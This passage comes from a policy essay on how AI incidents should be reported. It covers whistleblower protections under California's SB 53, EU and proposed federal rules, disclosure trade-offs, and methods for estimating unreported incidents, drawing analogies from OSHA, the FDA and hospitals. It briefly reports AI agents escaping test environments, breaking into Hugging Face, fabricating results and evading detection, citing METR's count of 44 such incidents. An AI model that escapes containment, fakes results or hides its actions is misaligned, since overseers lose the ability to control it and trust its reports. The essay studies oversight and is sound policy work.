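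The New York Times reported in 2001 that other outsiders, a group of injury lawyers and a safety consultant, had identified the pattern sooner, in 1996, and kept quiet. They were independent of the manufacturer, but they did not tell NHTSA because they feared that an inconclusive investigation would damage their clients' lawsuits.

Congress responded in November 2000 with a law requiring carmakers and tyre makers to send NHTSA regular data on complaints, injury claims and deaths, and to report foreign recalls. Someone still has to read the data, but NHTSA no longer has to rely on an insurance researcher to spot a pattern in claims that the manufacturer also holds.

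Outsiders have already filled this role in AI. Hugging Face detected the July break-in before OpenAI had linked it to its own tests, and independent researchers found the agents' edits on the German wiki. California lets members of the public report critical safety incidents. Under *Senate Bill No. 53*, however, the state's emergency office must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's, so it could legally leave a warning from someone like Sam Boyden about an AI model unread.

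### False tips, bypassed managers and secrets

Opponents of outside reporting fear that it will overwhelm an authority with bad tips. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, about 12,000 of them from two people. It also denied awards to 275 people and barred five from the programme for frivolous claims. Handling such tips is a real burden, but a filter for repeat senders would remove much of it. Dyck and colleagues found that rewards helped to detect fraud against the government without increasing frivolous lawsuits. A small state office that received even 1,000 technical allegations about AI models might struggle more than the SEC does, because it would have fewer people able to tell a serious allegation from a misunderstanding.

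Companies also object that rewards tempt staff to go straight to the government when a manager could have fixed the problem sooner. In its annual reports from the late 2010s, the SEC said that about four in five insiders who won awards had first raised the matter internally or knew that their superiors were aware of it. These figures exclude people whose tips earned nothing, so they may not describe the typical informant. The SEC can pay more to people who used their company's internal reporting system and less to those who undermined it. In 2025 it reduced no awards for undermining the internal system, but it reduced eight because the informant had waited too long to report.

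The wording of a law can encourage employees to bypass their managers. In 2018 the US Supreme Court held that the Dodd-Frank Act, which created the SEC programme, protects people from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC. An employee who tells only a supervisor must rely on other laws. A law can avoid this problem by protecting internal and external reports equally, as SB 53 does for the staff it covers.

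Confidentiality agreements are harder to assess, because nobody can count the warnings they prevent. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that such agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". They asked companies not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement demand after press coverage, not because a law required it.

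AI companies have secrets worth keeping, such as model weights and unpatched security flaws. A law can protect these secrets by limiting whom employees may tell, without letting contracts silence employees altogether. SB 53 forbids developers from making contracts that block protected reports, and exempts those reports from the state's public records law. An engineer can therefore report a security flaw to the Attorney General without hackers being able to get the report through a public records request.

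### What the AI laws protect

| | California's SB 53 | EU rules | Proposed federal act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former workers, contractors, suppliers' staff and job applicants | Employees; a 2026 version adds contractors |
| What they may report | Breaches of the Act; specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | Actual or likely breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of law; substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security |
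| To whom | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, or covered colleagues able to investigate | The employer or an authority; the public in some cases | Government bodies or people inside the firm |
| After retaliation | Lawsuit, court orders and legal fees | Compensation and interim relief in national courts | Labor Department complaint, then federal court |

The strongest part of California's law is its burden of proof. An employee need only show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. This matters because employers rarely admit to retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination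 against a male employee, which she denies. An outsider has little hope of establishing which account is true.

The Act's main weakness is that it covers so few people. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards. An infrastructure engineer who noticed strange traffic leaving a test environment would probably not be covered, because managing catastrophic risk is not that engineer's job. California's general whistleblower law would still protect a report that the developer had broken the law, but not necessarily a warning about a danger that breaks no law. The Act also refers only to employees, which leaves out contractors such as the staff of the testing company Irregular, who were well placed to see what went wrong in its tests.

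Even covered staff who report a danger that breaks no law are protected only if the danger meets the Act's high threshold for a catastrophic risk. An employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in might not have reasonably believed that it would be so severe. The employee could instead report that the developer had failed to follow its published safety framework, which breaches the Act whatever the harm. How much this helps depends on how much the developer promised in the framework.

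Large developers in California must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and brief officers and directors quarterly. Illinois will require the same from January 2027, and will let covered employees use the Attorney General's workplace hotline. California's SB 53 already contains these internal duties, although Davis Wright Tremaine describes Illinois's as going beyond California's approach. Illinois's general whistleblower law, as amended in 2025, may matter more, because it covers employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if no law has been broken.

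New York's AI law has no whistleblower provisions, but staff there may have better protection than staff in California. New York's general labour law covers reports of substantial and specific public dangers, and it protects former employees and many independent contractors.

The EU's protections cover the widest range of people. The Commission's AI Office opened an encrypted, anonymous reporting channel in November 2025, and the EU's general whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. If a worker shows that they made a report and then suffered harm, the employer must prove that it acted on other grounds. The directive also protects people who go public if an authority fails to act in time or the public faces imminent danger. It does not cover reports of dangers that breach no EU rule, but such cases are rarer for the most powerful models because the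 AI Act requires their providers to assess and reduce systemic risks. A researcher in San Francisco could send the AI Office a tip, but if fired for it would probably have to rely on American law.

A federal law could extend protection across the United States to people who report dangers that break no law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the proposals would also bar contracts that force employees to take retaliation claims to private arbitration, but neither had become law when they wrote in August.

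### How staff have used these channels so far

Much of what the public has learned from AI companies' staff has come through the press, as it did in the wiki incident. In late September, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed staff warnings about weak oversight of model testing in order to keep releases on schedule (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The same month, New York's attorney general invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a portal that accepts anonymous complaints (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026).

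Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's xAI, sued the company in June 2026. He alleges that a co-founder fired him for raising safety concerns, just before he was due to give a presentation on the subject to the company's leaders. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that xAI did not immediately respond. The dismissal took place in September 2025, before SB 53's protections took effect, so the case will do little to clarify them.

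In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken policies on handling sensitive information and denied that the firings were about safety or speaking out. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was part of his job. The researchers said the company's statements about their dismissals had discouraged others from speaking freely, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

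Whichever account is right, SB 53 does not list outside evaluators among the people staff may safely report to. A developer could therefore invite an auditor in and punish an employee for answering the auditor's questions too fully, without breaching that part of the Act. Adding auditors and evaluators to the list would be a small change, and it would matter even more in Illinois once its audits begin.

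The first official count of staff reports will come from California, where from January 2027 the Attorney General must send the legislature and governor a yearly anonymized summary of the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed.

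## Deciding who sees the reports

Suppose the pump maker tells an authority that a worn valve can double the dose. The authority can keep the report to itself, send other pump makers a version without the company's name, or publish it with the name.

If the authority keeps the report confidential, the company has little to fear from writing frankly, but other makers may repeat the fault, and outsiders can't tell whether the authority acted on it. An anonymous version lets other makers check their own valves, but it puts no pressure on the company responsible, and a nurse who reads it doesn't know which pump to watch. Publishing the name helps the nurse and gives hospitals a reason to demand a repair, but it also gives the company a reason to write as little as possible or not to report at all.

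NASA can remove names from pilots' reports because a confusing runway sign is just as dangerous no matter who misread it. But when a report is about a faulty product, readers often need the product's name most.

### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

The strongest evidence for publicity comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces American workplace-safety rules. OSHA and its state counterparts inspected fewer than 1% of the workplaces they covered in 2016. In May 2009, OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff of $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the rest. It did not announce the cutoff.

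*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used the cutoff as a natural experiment. A workplace fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but only the first gets a press release, so any later difference between their neighbours is probably due to the publicity. After a press release, other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres had 73% fewer violations. Earlier research found that an inspection reduces later violations at the inspected site by at most 48%. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release. Johnson's 2017 draft had put the figure at 40 or more, so the exact number is uncertain, but both estimates are large. The draft also found fewer inspections triggered by serious accidents, which suggests that work became safer and that employers were not just improving their paperwork.

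The improvement appeared only where unions were strong. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) attributes this to workers' ability to use bad publicity to demand changes when a union bargains for them. Publicity may do much less where none of its readers have leverage over the company.

OSHA was also publicising what its own inspectors had found, so a company could not avoid a press release by keeping quiet, whereas a company deciding whether to report its own incident may avoid publicity by staying silent. Suppose bad publicity costs the pump maker 20. If the authority publishes every report with the company's name, reporting costs 20 more, while silence costs only 2 more on average, because outsiders find one hidden defect in ten. If the authority names only the companies it catches, silence still costs 2 more and reporting costs nothing extra. Johnson's results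 therefore give more support to naming companies that hid incidents than to naming companies that reported them.

### Telling the people at risk

By the end of 2009, 45 American states had data breach laws that required firms to tell people when their personal data had been lost or stolen. Customers who are told can freeze their credit or close accounts, and firms may improve their security to avoid having to tell them.

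Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, compared identity theft complaints across states as they adopted these laws at different times between 2002 and 2009. They estimated that the laws cut identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1%. In the working version, they explain that they did not simply count breaches because firms disclose more of them once the law requires it, so breaches appear to rise even if security improves.

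Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, separated the effects of different provisions. A basic duty to notify customers reduced reports of identity theft by about 3% to 5%, and a duty to tell a state regulator reduced them by about 10%. Forcing firms to disclose breaches they considered low-risk increased identity theft reports by about 5%, possibly because people who receive many pointless warnings stop reading them. The larger effect of telling a regulator suggests that an authority can do something useful with a report besides passing it on.

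Researchers disagree about whether breach notification laws work. Greenwood and Vaaler (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no fall in breaches or in later misuse of data. *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* reports a significant fall in breaches, and finds that firms covered by the laws were more likely to appoint executives who specialise in IT. More complete reporting could hide a real fall in breaches, but it is a less convincing explanation for why Greenwood and Vaaler found no fall in misuse. The benefit of these laws is probably modest.

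Customers may not punish a firm for a data breach enough to worry other firms. In 2014 criminals stole about 56 million card numbers from Home Depot, the American home-improvement chain. In *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) compared 188 Home Depot stores within three miles of its main rival, Lowe's, with 114 that were farther away. If angry customers were leaving, the stores near a Lowe's should have lost more business. The researchers detected no such loss in the weeks after the news broke. Their sales estimate is too imprecise to rule out a 10% fall, but the figures for store visits make a fall of more than about 5% unlikely.

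### When publication changes the records

In 1990 New York State began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill its patients were. It later published rates for individual surgeons, after a newspaper sued to get them. Edward Hannan and colleagues reported in 1994 that the share of patients who died fell from 3.5% in 1989 to 2.8% in 1992, a drop of about a fifth. The adjusted rate fell further, by 41%, because the patients had become much sicker according to their records.

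In 1995, Jesse Green and Neil Wintfeld examined those records and found that the share of patients listed as having chronic lung disease had risen from about 7% to 17% in two years. Hospitals may have recorded such conditions carelessly before anyone scrutinized the records, and some patients may really have been sicker. But a hospital could also improve its published score by listing more conditions, and readers could not tell from the published rates which had happened.

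A similar doubt applies to the national register of toxic chemicals, in which American companies report their own releases. Romanosky and colleagues cite research showing that the firms whose share prices fell most when the register came out went on to cut their emissions the most. Some of that reduction may have been a change in how firms estimated their emissions. An authority that publishes companies' own figures therefore needs to check a sample of them against the underlying records.

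### The hidden device reports

Keeping reports out of public view also has drawbacks. In 1997 the FDA began letting some medical device manufacturers send quarterly summaries of well-known problems instead of reporting each event separately. The summaries went into a database that the public could not see. By the time the programme ended in June 2019, the agency had granted 108 exemptions from individual reporting, according to Shuren's *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*. Lupkin (2019), in *Five things found in the FDA's hidden device database*, counted 5.7 million incidents in the files the FDA then released.

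The programme began for a sensible reason. In *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*, former FDA official Larry Kessler told KFF Health News that about 15 people had to review thousands of reports a month. Many were so similar that reading them one by one was "mind-numbing". A spreadsheet made it easier to spot a new problem or a sudden increase in an old one. The FDA originally published the list of exempt devices but later stopped, and even Robert Califf, who was deputy commissioner and then commissioner between 2015 and 2017, said he had never heard of the programme.

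Surgeons were among those who did not know about the hidden database. Douglas Kwazneski was helping to remove an appendix when the surgical stapler, which cuts and seals tissue, locked up. He searched the FDA's public database and found nothing about the problem. When he surveyed leading surgeons, more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. In 2016 the public database received 84 reports of stapler problems, while the hidden one received nearly 10,000.

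The public record was somewhat fuller than those figures suggest, because many reports were filed under "staples" instead of "staplers". *FDA Flags 41,000 Adverse Event Reports Linked to Surgical Staplers, Staples* (Mulero, 2019) describes public reports under both headings from 2011 to early 2018, including 366 deaths. According to KFF Health News' *More Than Half Of Surgical Stapler Malfunctions Went To Hidden FDA Database*, more than 56,000 of the nearly 110,000 reports from 2011 to 2018 were hidden.

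Patients bore the risk. A surgeon testified that a stapler malfunction caused a 33-year-old woman to bleed to death in 2013. The manufacturer argued that her husband could not prove a specific defect, but it settled the case. In 2018 a man in Ohio suffered a brain injury after a stapler misfired, according to his family's lawsuit. The surgeon, the hospital and the manufacturer denied wrongdoing. Nobody can show that publishing the reports would have prevented either injury, but surgeons who had seen the true number of malfunctions could have chosen another device or prepared for a failure. Secrecy could also help sell an exempt device, because its sales staff could show doctors a public record that omitted most of the malfunctions.

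Manufacturers also filed reports under the exemption that it did not cover. Lupkin found 59 deaths that they should have reported elsewhere, and they appeared to have corrected only eight of those reports.

The FDA could have saved its reviewers' time without hiding anything, since a summary can be public. Its replacement programme publishes quarterly summaries of malfunctions and excludes deaths and serious injuries. But readers must be able to see easily how many events a report covers. Under a separate exemption, one manufacturer of pelvic mesh filed 1,175 injuries alleged in lawsuits as a single report, which anyone counting reports would take for one injury. According to the FDA's *MDR Data Files*, the old summaries are still not in the main database, so a surgeon has to know to look for them separately.

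The FDA's public reports offer other regulators a useful compromise. The agency removes trade secrets, patients' details, and the identity of the person and hospital that reported the event, but names the manufacturer and product. A nurse can therefore admit to a mistake without being named publicly, and other nurses can still learn which pump was involved.

### What the AI laws keep confidential

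Developers' incident reports and their assessments of risk from internal use are exempt from public records requests in California. The Attorney General and the state's emergency office may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies", according to CounselStack's copy of the statute. Before sharing a report, they must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security.

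That list does not mention other developers, or companies that a runaway model might attack. It also does not clearly cover officials in New York or Illinois. The three states regulate the same companies, so a developer will probably often have to send each state its own report. A more serious gap is that California's permission to share does not mention assessments of internal use. Arnold and Llerena find such limits confusing, since these assessments may contain the information that matters most for national security. They argue that the information is much less useful "locked away in a state agency in Illinois".

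California itself could also stop receiving reports if it accepts a federal reporting standard in place of its own, because the federal standard need not require developers to report anything to the state.

European law lets the European Commission and member states share confidential information with other countries under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI notified the Commission's AI Office of the Hugging Face break-in, which California had decided was not reportable. Under such an agreement, the US government could therefore receive incident reports that no American law requires.

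Confidential reports are more useful if the authority that holds them can act. The Governor of California released recommendations in November that would let the state order a developer to shut down a model in an emergency. Without powers like that, the public has to trust an office that may know of a danger but be unable to stop it.

### Too few companies to hide among

From January 2027, California's emergency office must produce an anonymized, aggregated yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. None had appeared by early December 2026. The office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. CalMatters (2025) pointed out that the public will not learn from the summary which models pose a threat.

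There are so few developers that removing their names will do little to protect them. A summary that mentioned the visa applications would identify Anthropic to anyone who follows the news. The office could write "one loss-of-control incident" instead, but no engineer could learn anything from that.

Anonymity may also fail because innocent companies want to clear their names. Suppose the law covers five developers and the summary records one fatal incident. Customers might suspect all five. The four that had no such incident would gain by saying so, and their statements would expose the fifth. Grossman made this argument about sellers of apples, and it should apply better here than in most markets because customers can assume that each developer knows whether it reported a death. The state's promise to remove a developer's name therefore gives the developer little reason to be more candid.

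### Details that would help an attacker

A regulator can name a company and still keep dangerous details secret. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. Publishing the flaw before it was fixed would have let criminals use it. Publishing a method of evading a developer's monitoring, or the instructions a model gave for making a weapon, carries the same risk.

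Most of these secrets need to be kept only for a time. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, but instructions for a biological weapon may have to stay secret permanently. A developer that asks for secrecy should have to identify the dangerous details and say how long they will remain dangerous. Otherwise it could use "security" to hide merely embarrassing facts, such as how long it took to notice that a model had escaped.

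Keeping reports confidential creates its own risk, because an office that holds records of every developer's unfixed weaknesses is an attractive target. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) drew on feedback from 23 experts, which included concerns that incident reports could leak and that the reporting system itself could be attacked. A thorough report on an AI agent might include its memory, messages, logs and access to other software, which could also expose customers' personal data. An authority can limit the damage by ordering the developer to preserve the raw logs and inspecting them on the developer's premises.

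Too much secrecy also wastes expertise. Arnold and Llerena observe that most of the people able to analyse the Hugging Face break-in work outside government. Many of the best questions about it came from academics, online sceptics and employees of OpenAI and its competitors, all working from public facts.

A regulator could meet most of these needs by splitting each report into parts and releasing them separately:

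| Part of the report | Who sees it | When |
|---|---|---|
| First notice | The authority and anyone in immediate danger | At once |
| Technical warning, without the company's name | Other developers and exposed companies | As soon as it is safe to send |
| Company, product, date, harm and repair | The public | After the repair, or at once if users can protect themselves |
| Individuals' accounts of their mistakes | The authority's investigators | Not published |
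| Attack methods | Specialists with a need to know | Not published while still dangerous |

Companies that report would benefit from the delay before publication. If the authority discovers that a company has hidden an incident, it could name the company immediately, withholding only the details that would help an attacker.

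## Estimating how much is missing

To judge whether a reporting regime works, an authority has to estimate how many incidents go unreported. It also needs that estimate to set penalties, because a firm's decision to hide an incident depends partly on its chance of getting caught.

A rise in reports doesn't show whether more incidents happened or people reported a larger share of them. Suppose nurses report 40 doubled doses one year and 60 the next. If there were 100 incidents in the first year, the reporting rate was 40%. The second year could have had 150 incidents at the same rate, or 80 incidents at a rate of 75%, in which case incidents fell while reports rose by half. In *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), a study by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), ten of 34 hospital administrators said their reporting data could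 be hard to interpret, and gave this kind of ambiguity as an example.

### Checking reports against patient records

Hospitals are a good place to measure under-reporting because doctors and nurses record what happens to each patient whether or not anyone files an incident report. Reviewers can look for harm in those records and then check the hospital's incident system for a matching report.

HHS OIG took a random sample of 780 patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, who left hospital in October 2008. Doctors read the 420 cases that an initial screening of the records had flagged as suspicious, and identified 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient. Hospitals supplied information on 293 of these. Their incident systems had captured 40, or 14%, including only two of the 18 that led to death or permanent disability.

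Administrators blamed most of the gap on confusion about what to report. They thought staff had not considered 62% of all the events reportable, often because nobody had made an obvious mistake or because the harm was a known side effect. Another 25% were of a kind staff usually reported. Staff had reported every patient fall in the sample, but only one of 17 events linked to catheters. The explanation is plausible because hospitals often train staff to report falls, but administrators also had a reason to blame confusion rather than fear among staff.

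HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in 2025, repeated the exercise for patients discharged in October 2018. Hospitals supplied information on 266 harm events, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. They had captured 94 (35%) and missed 49%, and the inspector general could not tell whether they had captured the other 16%. The true capture rate was therefore between 35% and 51%.

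TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* treats this as an improvement on 2012. Some of the change may be an improvement, but the later study also counted events that hospitals found by means other than staff reports. Reviews of medical records flagged 54% of the captured events, and real-time patient monitoring flagged 40%. Staff may therefore have been reporting little more than before.

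Even fewer events reached an outside authority. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events, and HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that they had reported five. Authorities therefore learned of at most a third of the reportable events, since some of the events that hospitals missed may also have been reportable. Nursing homes do somewhat better with falls, failing to report 43% of those that seriously injured and hospitalized residents on Medicare, according to a September 2025 finding listed in HHS OIG's *Adverse Events*.

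Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, compared three ways of finding harm, using 795 patient records from three large American hospitals with well-developed safety programmes. Reviewers using the Global Trigger Tool looked for clues, such as an order for an antidote, and read further when they found one. A doctor then had to confirm the harm. This method found 354 events, while automatic screening of discharge codes found 35 and the hospitals' own reporting systems found four. Rutberg, Risberg and Sjödahl (2014), in *Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital*, used the same tool and found that staff had reported 6% of the cases it identified.

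Record reviews miss harm that nobody wrote down, and reviewers don't always agree about what counts. *Variation in detected adverse events using trigger tools* (Eggenschwiler, Rutjes and colleagues, 2022) combined 54 studies and found an average of 30 harmful events per 100 admissions. The results varied so much that a new study could be expected to find anywhere from about 5 to 165. If staff report three events per 100 admissions, that is 10% of the harm when reviewers find 30 events, but 60% when they find five. HHS OIG also warned that hospitals might have lost old reports or declined to release them, which would make its 14% figure too low.

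### Matching two incomplete lists

If no complete set of records exists, an authority can compare two incomplete ones. This method is called capture-recapture because biologists used it to count wild animals by catching and marking some, then seeing how many of those turned up in a later catch.

Suppose a regulator's list contains 60 pump incidents and an insurer's list contains 50, with 20 on both. The regulator has therefore caught 20 of the insurer's 50, or 40%. If it is equally good at catching incidents the insurer doesn't know about, its 60 incidents are 40% of the total, which must be 150. The same calculation in one line is:

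total = first list × second list ÷ overlap = 60 × 50 ÷ 20 = 150

The two lists contain 60 + 50 − 20 = 90 different incidents, so 60 are missing from both.

This works only if the lists are independent, meaning that an incident on one list is no more or less likely than any other to be on the other. Suppose there really were 150 incidents, and each list still has the same length, but the overlap changes:

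| How the lists are related | Overlap | Known incidents | Estimated missing | Actually missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20 | 90 | 60 | 60 |
| The insurer hears of many incidents from the regulator | 40 | 70 | 5 | 80 |
| People who tell one rarely bother to tell the other | 10 | 100 | 200 | 50 |

When one list feeds the other, reporting looks almost complete even though more than half the incidents are missing. The method also cannot count incidents that could never reach either list. If another 100 pumps doubled a dose in patients' homes, where neither the regulator nor the insurer could learn of it, the estimate would stay at 150 while the true total would be 250.

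If the authority has removed names and dates from its reports, it may miss some matches, which makes the overlap too small and the estimate too high. If there is no overlap, the formula cannot produce an estimate. The three counts published by Classen and colleagues add up to their total of 393 events, so they show no overlap.

### Injured workers and damaged ships

Boden and Ozonoff (2008), in *Capture–Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses*, applied the method to injuries that kept people off work in six American states between 1998 and 2001. They matched workers' compensation claims with injuries that employers had reported to a federal survey. For Minnesota, after scaling up the survey sample, they counted 112,251 injuries in the claims and 117,154 in the survey, with 75,916 in both. The formula gives a total of about 173,000, of which nearly 20,000 were in neither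 source. Across the six states, about 69,000 injuries, or 8% of the estimated total, were missing from both sources.

The true number is probably higher, because the lists are linked. The same person at a company may fill in the survey and file the claims, and an injury that a worker never mentions to a supervisor will rarely reach either. When Boden and Ozonoff assumed that the odds of a claim were five times as high for an injury in the survey as for one outside it, the estimated share of New Mexico injuries that appeared in at least one source fell from 84% to 57%. Researchers can't tell from two lists alone how strongly they are linked, so they have to assume a figure or find a third list.

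The method may be more useful for finding out whose injuries go unreported. Kreshpaj, Bodin and colleagues (2021), in *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers*, matched Sweden's official injury register with an insurer's records for 2013. They estimated that 22.6% of injuries to workers in the least secure jobs were missing from both, compared with 15.0% for workers in secure jobs. The real difference may be larger, since a worker who fears dismissal may avoid both lists. (The paper's text gives 13,522 missing injuries overall, but the simple formula applied to its totals gives about 16,100, which fits its percentages better.)

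Severity also mattered in Sweden, where an estimated 18.1% of injuries that did not lead to hospital care were missing, compared with 3.4% of those that led to a hospital stay. American hospitals were no better at capturing more serious harm to patients than less serious harm. An injured worker who arrives at a hospital has clearly had an accident, whereas staff may see a patient's death from bleeding as a complication of the illness or its treatment.

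*Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* reports that in Norway, estimates from two overlapping registers agreed with the number of work deaths found in four registers. This suggests that the method can work well, but deaths at work are hard to hide, so most regulators would face a harder task.

Estimates of how many ship accidents go unreported can be very uncertain. Hassel, Asbjornslett and Hole, in *Underreporting of maritime accidents to vessel accident databases*, compared a commercial database with the records of several countries' maritime authorities from 2005 to 2009, using several methods that made different assumptions about how the lists were linked. Sormunen, Hänninen and Kujala report the study's finding that the authorities in Denmark, Norway and Sweden heard of between 13% and 94% of accidents to ships under their flags. They also cite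 a study of tankers registered in Norway, which found that the Norwegian authority had recorded at most 41% of accidents and the commercial database at most 30%. The tanker figures give Norway a clear reason to look for missing reports, but the 13% to 94% range is too wide to show whether an authority hears of very few accidents or nearly all of them.

### Separating violations from detection

An authority with its own inspectors can learn something about how many violations they miss by comparing their results. Jonathan Feinstein's *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (1989) starts from the problem that an inspector who finds nothing may have visited a plant that follows the rules or missed a violation. Suppose two inspectors visit similar plants and neither chooses which ones. The first records violations on 30% of visits and the second on 15%. If the recorded violations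 are real, the second inspector must be missing at least half of the violations at the plants they visit.

Feinstein's statistical model extends this reasoning to many different inspectors and plants. It uses facts about a plant to estimate the chance that it was breaking the rules, and facts about the inspection, such as who carried it out, to estimate the chance that a violation was detected. Inspectors differed considerably in how much they detected, which implies that some violations were missed.

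Comparing inspectors shows what a better inspector would have found, but not what all of them miss. To estimate that as well, researchers have to assume a particular mathematical relationship between the facts about an inspection and the chance of detection, and they may not be able to check that assumption against the data. The estimate will also be wrong if the regulator sends its strictest inspectors to the worst plants. Random assignment, as in the Gujarat pollution experiment, would prevent this.

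### Late reports and falling share prices

The dates on reports can show which firms report late. American makers of medical devices generally have 30 days after learning of a death, serious injury or malfunction to report it to the FDA. Everhart and colleagues (2025, *BMJ*) compared the date each manufacturer said it learned of an event with the date the FDA received the report, for more than four million reports from late 2019 to 2022. About 71% arrived within 30 days and about 14% were late, most of them by more than six months after the manufacturer learned of the event. The rest had missing or invalid dates. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports.

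The manufacturers supplied the starting dates, so a firm could appear punctual by claiming to have learned of an event later than it did. The study also doesn't cover reports that never arrived, although a firm that sends many reports late is a sensible place to look for missing ones.

Knowing the usual delay helps an authority interpret its latest figures. Suppose 40% of the reports that firms eventually file arrive within three months of the incident. If the authority has 20 reports of incidents that happened about three months ago, it should expect about 50 in the end. Without this correction, the most recent period will nearly always look safer than it was.

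Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, used share prices to compare attacks that companies had disclosed with attacks that companies had withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share values fell by about 3.6% in the month when a withheld attack became public, but by only 0.7% for a disclosed one. The researchers concluded that managers tend to withhold the more severe attacks. If so, the disclosed attacks would understate the total damage even more than they understate the number of attacks.

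They also estimated that managers disclose an attack once investors think there is about a 40% chance that one has happened. This does not mean that companies report 40% of attacks. The larger fall after a withheld attack may partly reflect investors' anger at the concealment. The study also can't include attacks that nobody outside the company discovered.

### What the public lists of AI incidents can show

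The public databases of AI incidents draw mostly on news coverage, which makes them unsuitable for estimating how many incidents are missing. Any two of them would include incidents that were reported in the news and miss the ones that companies kept to themselves, so matching their entries and applying the formula would at best estimate how many incidents journalists could have found.

The disclosures of summer 2026 have a similar problem. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had described the Hugging Face break-in, and Google confirmed its incidents after a newspaper reported them. A list of companies' own disclosures and a list of press reports would overlap heavily because entries on each had prompted entries on the other. As with the insurer that hears from the regulator, the formula would greatly overstate how complete disclosure was.

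The most useful collection so far draws on information from inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to extensive non-public information, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping from a test environment or making up results. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* scores each one on how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task and what it did to avoid detection, and 25 of the incidents involved both.

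These 44 incidents are a minimum. METR adds more as it finds them, and it can't calculate a rate without knowing how many tasks the agents carried out. The 25 also don't show that most misbehaving agents are deceptive. People may be more likely to write up a striking deception than a dull mistake, while the most successful deceptions may never be discovered. OpenAI reportedly admitted to more than 80 losses of control during testing, nearly twice METR's total for all developers, but nobody can match those cases to METR's without a public list of them.

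Before estimating how many incidents are missing, an authority would have to decide what counts as one. The Decoder reports that the agents that attacked Hugging Face carried out about 17,600 actions over two and a half days and also compromised login details on four other platforms. That could be one incident, five or thousands. Counting one incident for each outside organisation affected would give five, and would allow a fair comparison with Anthropic's break-ins at three organisations.

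### Sampling the logs

The hospital method is the most practical of these for AI today. Developers can log what an agent does, much as a patient's chart records treatment, and an authority could compare a sample of those logs with the incidents the developer has recorded.

Suppose a developer's agents carry out a million tasks in three months. A program searches the logs for triggers, such as a connection to an unapproved address or the use of a password that nobody gave the agent. It flags 2,000 tasks, and reviewers confirm that 40 were incidents. The developer's own incident list contains 10 of those 40, or a quarter.

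The triggers will miss some incidents, so reviewers should also read a random sample of the tasks that the program did not flag. If they read 3,000 and find nothing, there could still be almost 1,000 incidents among the 998,000 unflagged tasks, at the usual 95% confidence level. To lower that limit to 40, they would have to read about 75,000 and find nothing. They would need AI's help to read that many, and the model that METR used to study the Hugging Face break-in made errors. The authority could measure such errors by adding invented incidents to the logs and counting how many the reviewers catch.

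For this to work, a developer would have to keep:

- a count of all tasks, including abandoned ones;
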